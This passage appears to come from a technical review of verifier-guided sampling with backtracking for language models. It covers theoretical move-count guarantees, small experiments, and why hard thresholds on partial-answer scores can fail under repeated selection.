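The main guarantee assumes that every estimate is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value and that the program can score finished answers exactly. For answers of $H$ steps, the program then makes a number of moves proportional to $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$, ignoring logarithmic factors. After these moves, it has a finished answer with probability at least $1/(8(1+\varepsilon)H)$, and finished answers follow the target distribution as closely as the developer chooses. If the answer isn't finished, the program runs again, which brings the total to about $H^3$ moves. Rohatgi and colleagues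 note that a known modification reduces this to $H^2$.

For 18 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the guaranteed chance that one run ends with a finished answer is only 1 in 216. A second guarantee needs the estimates to be accurate only on average over the target distribution, but the number of moves it requires grows with $H^5$. It ensures only that most good answers don't become too rare.

The version used in the experiments stops at the first finished answer, which saves time but can distort the output, so the guarantees don't cover it. In the letter task with trained verifiers, its output was closer to the ideal distribution than the same sampler's output without backtracking, and the advantage grew with length. In a task with late feedback, it found correct answers faster once the verifier had learned to recognize mistakes after they were made.

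The tests with language models were small. Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, and the error in the distribution of their lengths was 69.8 with backtracking and 92.2 without, a difference of about two standard errors. The types of test case and the share of distinct ones were about the same with both methods. In another test, the model had to write English without the letter "e", and GPT-4o-mini usually judged the text from backtracking more coherent. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that most of these gains took extra compute.

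One test did roughly match the budgets and included a hard rule. A small model trained on balanced brackets had to complete an unusual 16-bracket opening. The test compared VGB with per-block best-of-N, which keeps the highest-valued block of text, and with per-block sampling in proportion to value. The baselines used blocks of 1 to 16 tokens and up to 32 candidates, which allowed them slightly more generator calls than VGB. Once the verifier had trained for a few rounds, no setting of either baseline was both more accurate and more varied than VGB. Sampling in proportion to value is a soft rule, but neither baseline could backtrack, so this result favours backtracking and doesn't show that a soft rule alone is enough.

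### Where the advantage of a hard threshold breaks down

If a higher score always means a higher chance of being correct, a hard threshold is the most accurate rule for finished answers at a given number of draws. Scores for unfinished text can fail to meet this condition even when they are perfectly calibrated, because they predict what happens if the generator continues without selection, while the program keeps selecting.

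Suppose prefix A leads to a correct answer 50% of the time, but the verifier gives all of A's finished answers the same score. Prefix B leads to a correct answer 40% of the time, and the verifier identifies B's correct answers perfectly. Selecting among A's finished answers can't raise accuracy above 50%. With B, the program can redraw the ending until the verifier finds a correct answer, which takes 2.5 draws on average and gives 100% accuracy. A threshold of 0.45 on the partial score keeps A and rejects B. Choosing between them at random would raise accuracy to 75%.

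A hard threshold would still be the best rule for each step if the score equaled the prefix's chance of success under the program's own later selection, minus a penalty for the draws still needed. The reasoning is the same as for the fair-cap stopping rule. But process reward models usually learn from continuations without selection, so their scores don't measure this quantity.

Repeated selection also moves the program's output further from the texts on which developers measured the verifier's errors. Keeping the top half of candidates at each of 18 steps can make a text up to $2^{18}$ times as likely as it was under the generator. If the steps are independent, the coverage coefficient $C$ defined earlier also reaches $2^{18}$, and the bound $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ on the average error in the output becomes $512\varepsilon$. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, which is very good for a single selection,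 then gives a bound of 0.512, which is too large to be much of a guarantee.

With evenly spread scores and many particles, Puri and colleagues' printed rule gives a coefficient of only about 4 after 18 rounds, and a bound of about $2\varepsilon$. But it selects less strongly than keeping the top half does. The steps it chooses average the 58th percentile, compared with the 75th. A hard rule that dropped only the worst few candidates at each step would also keep the coefficient low, so the strength of selection per step matters at least as much as the shape of the rule.

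Huang and colleagues' cautious algorithm could rely on a small mean squared error in the scores of finished answers. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a small error in the scores of unfinished text isn't enough when the text is long. They construct cases where this error is small under both the generator and the target distribution, yet any method that relies on these scores produces a large share of good answers exponentially less often than it should. The proof doesn't cover methods that can check finished answers exactly.
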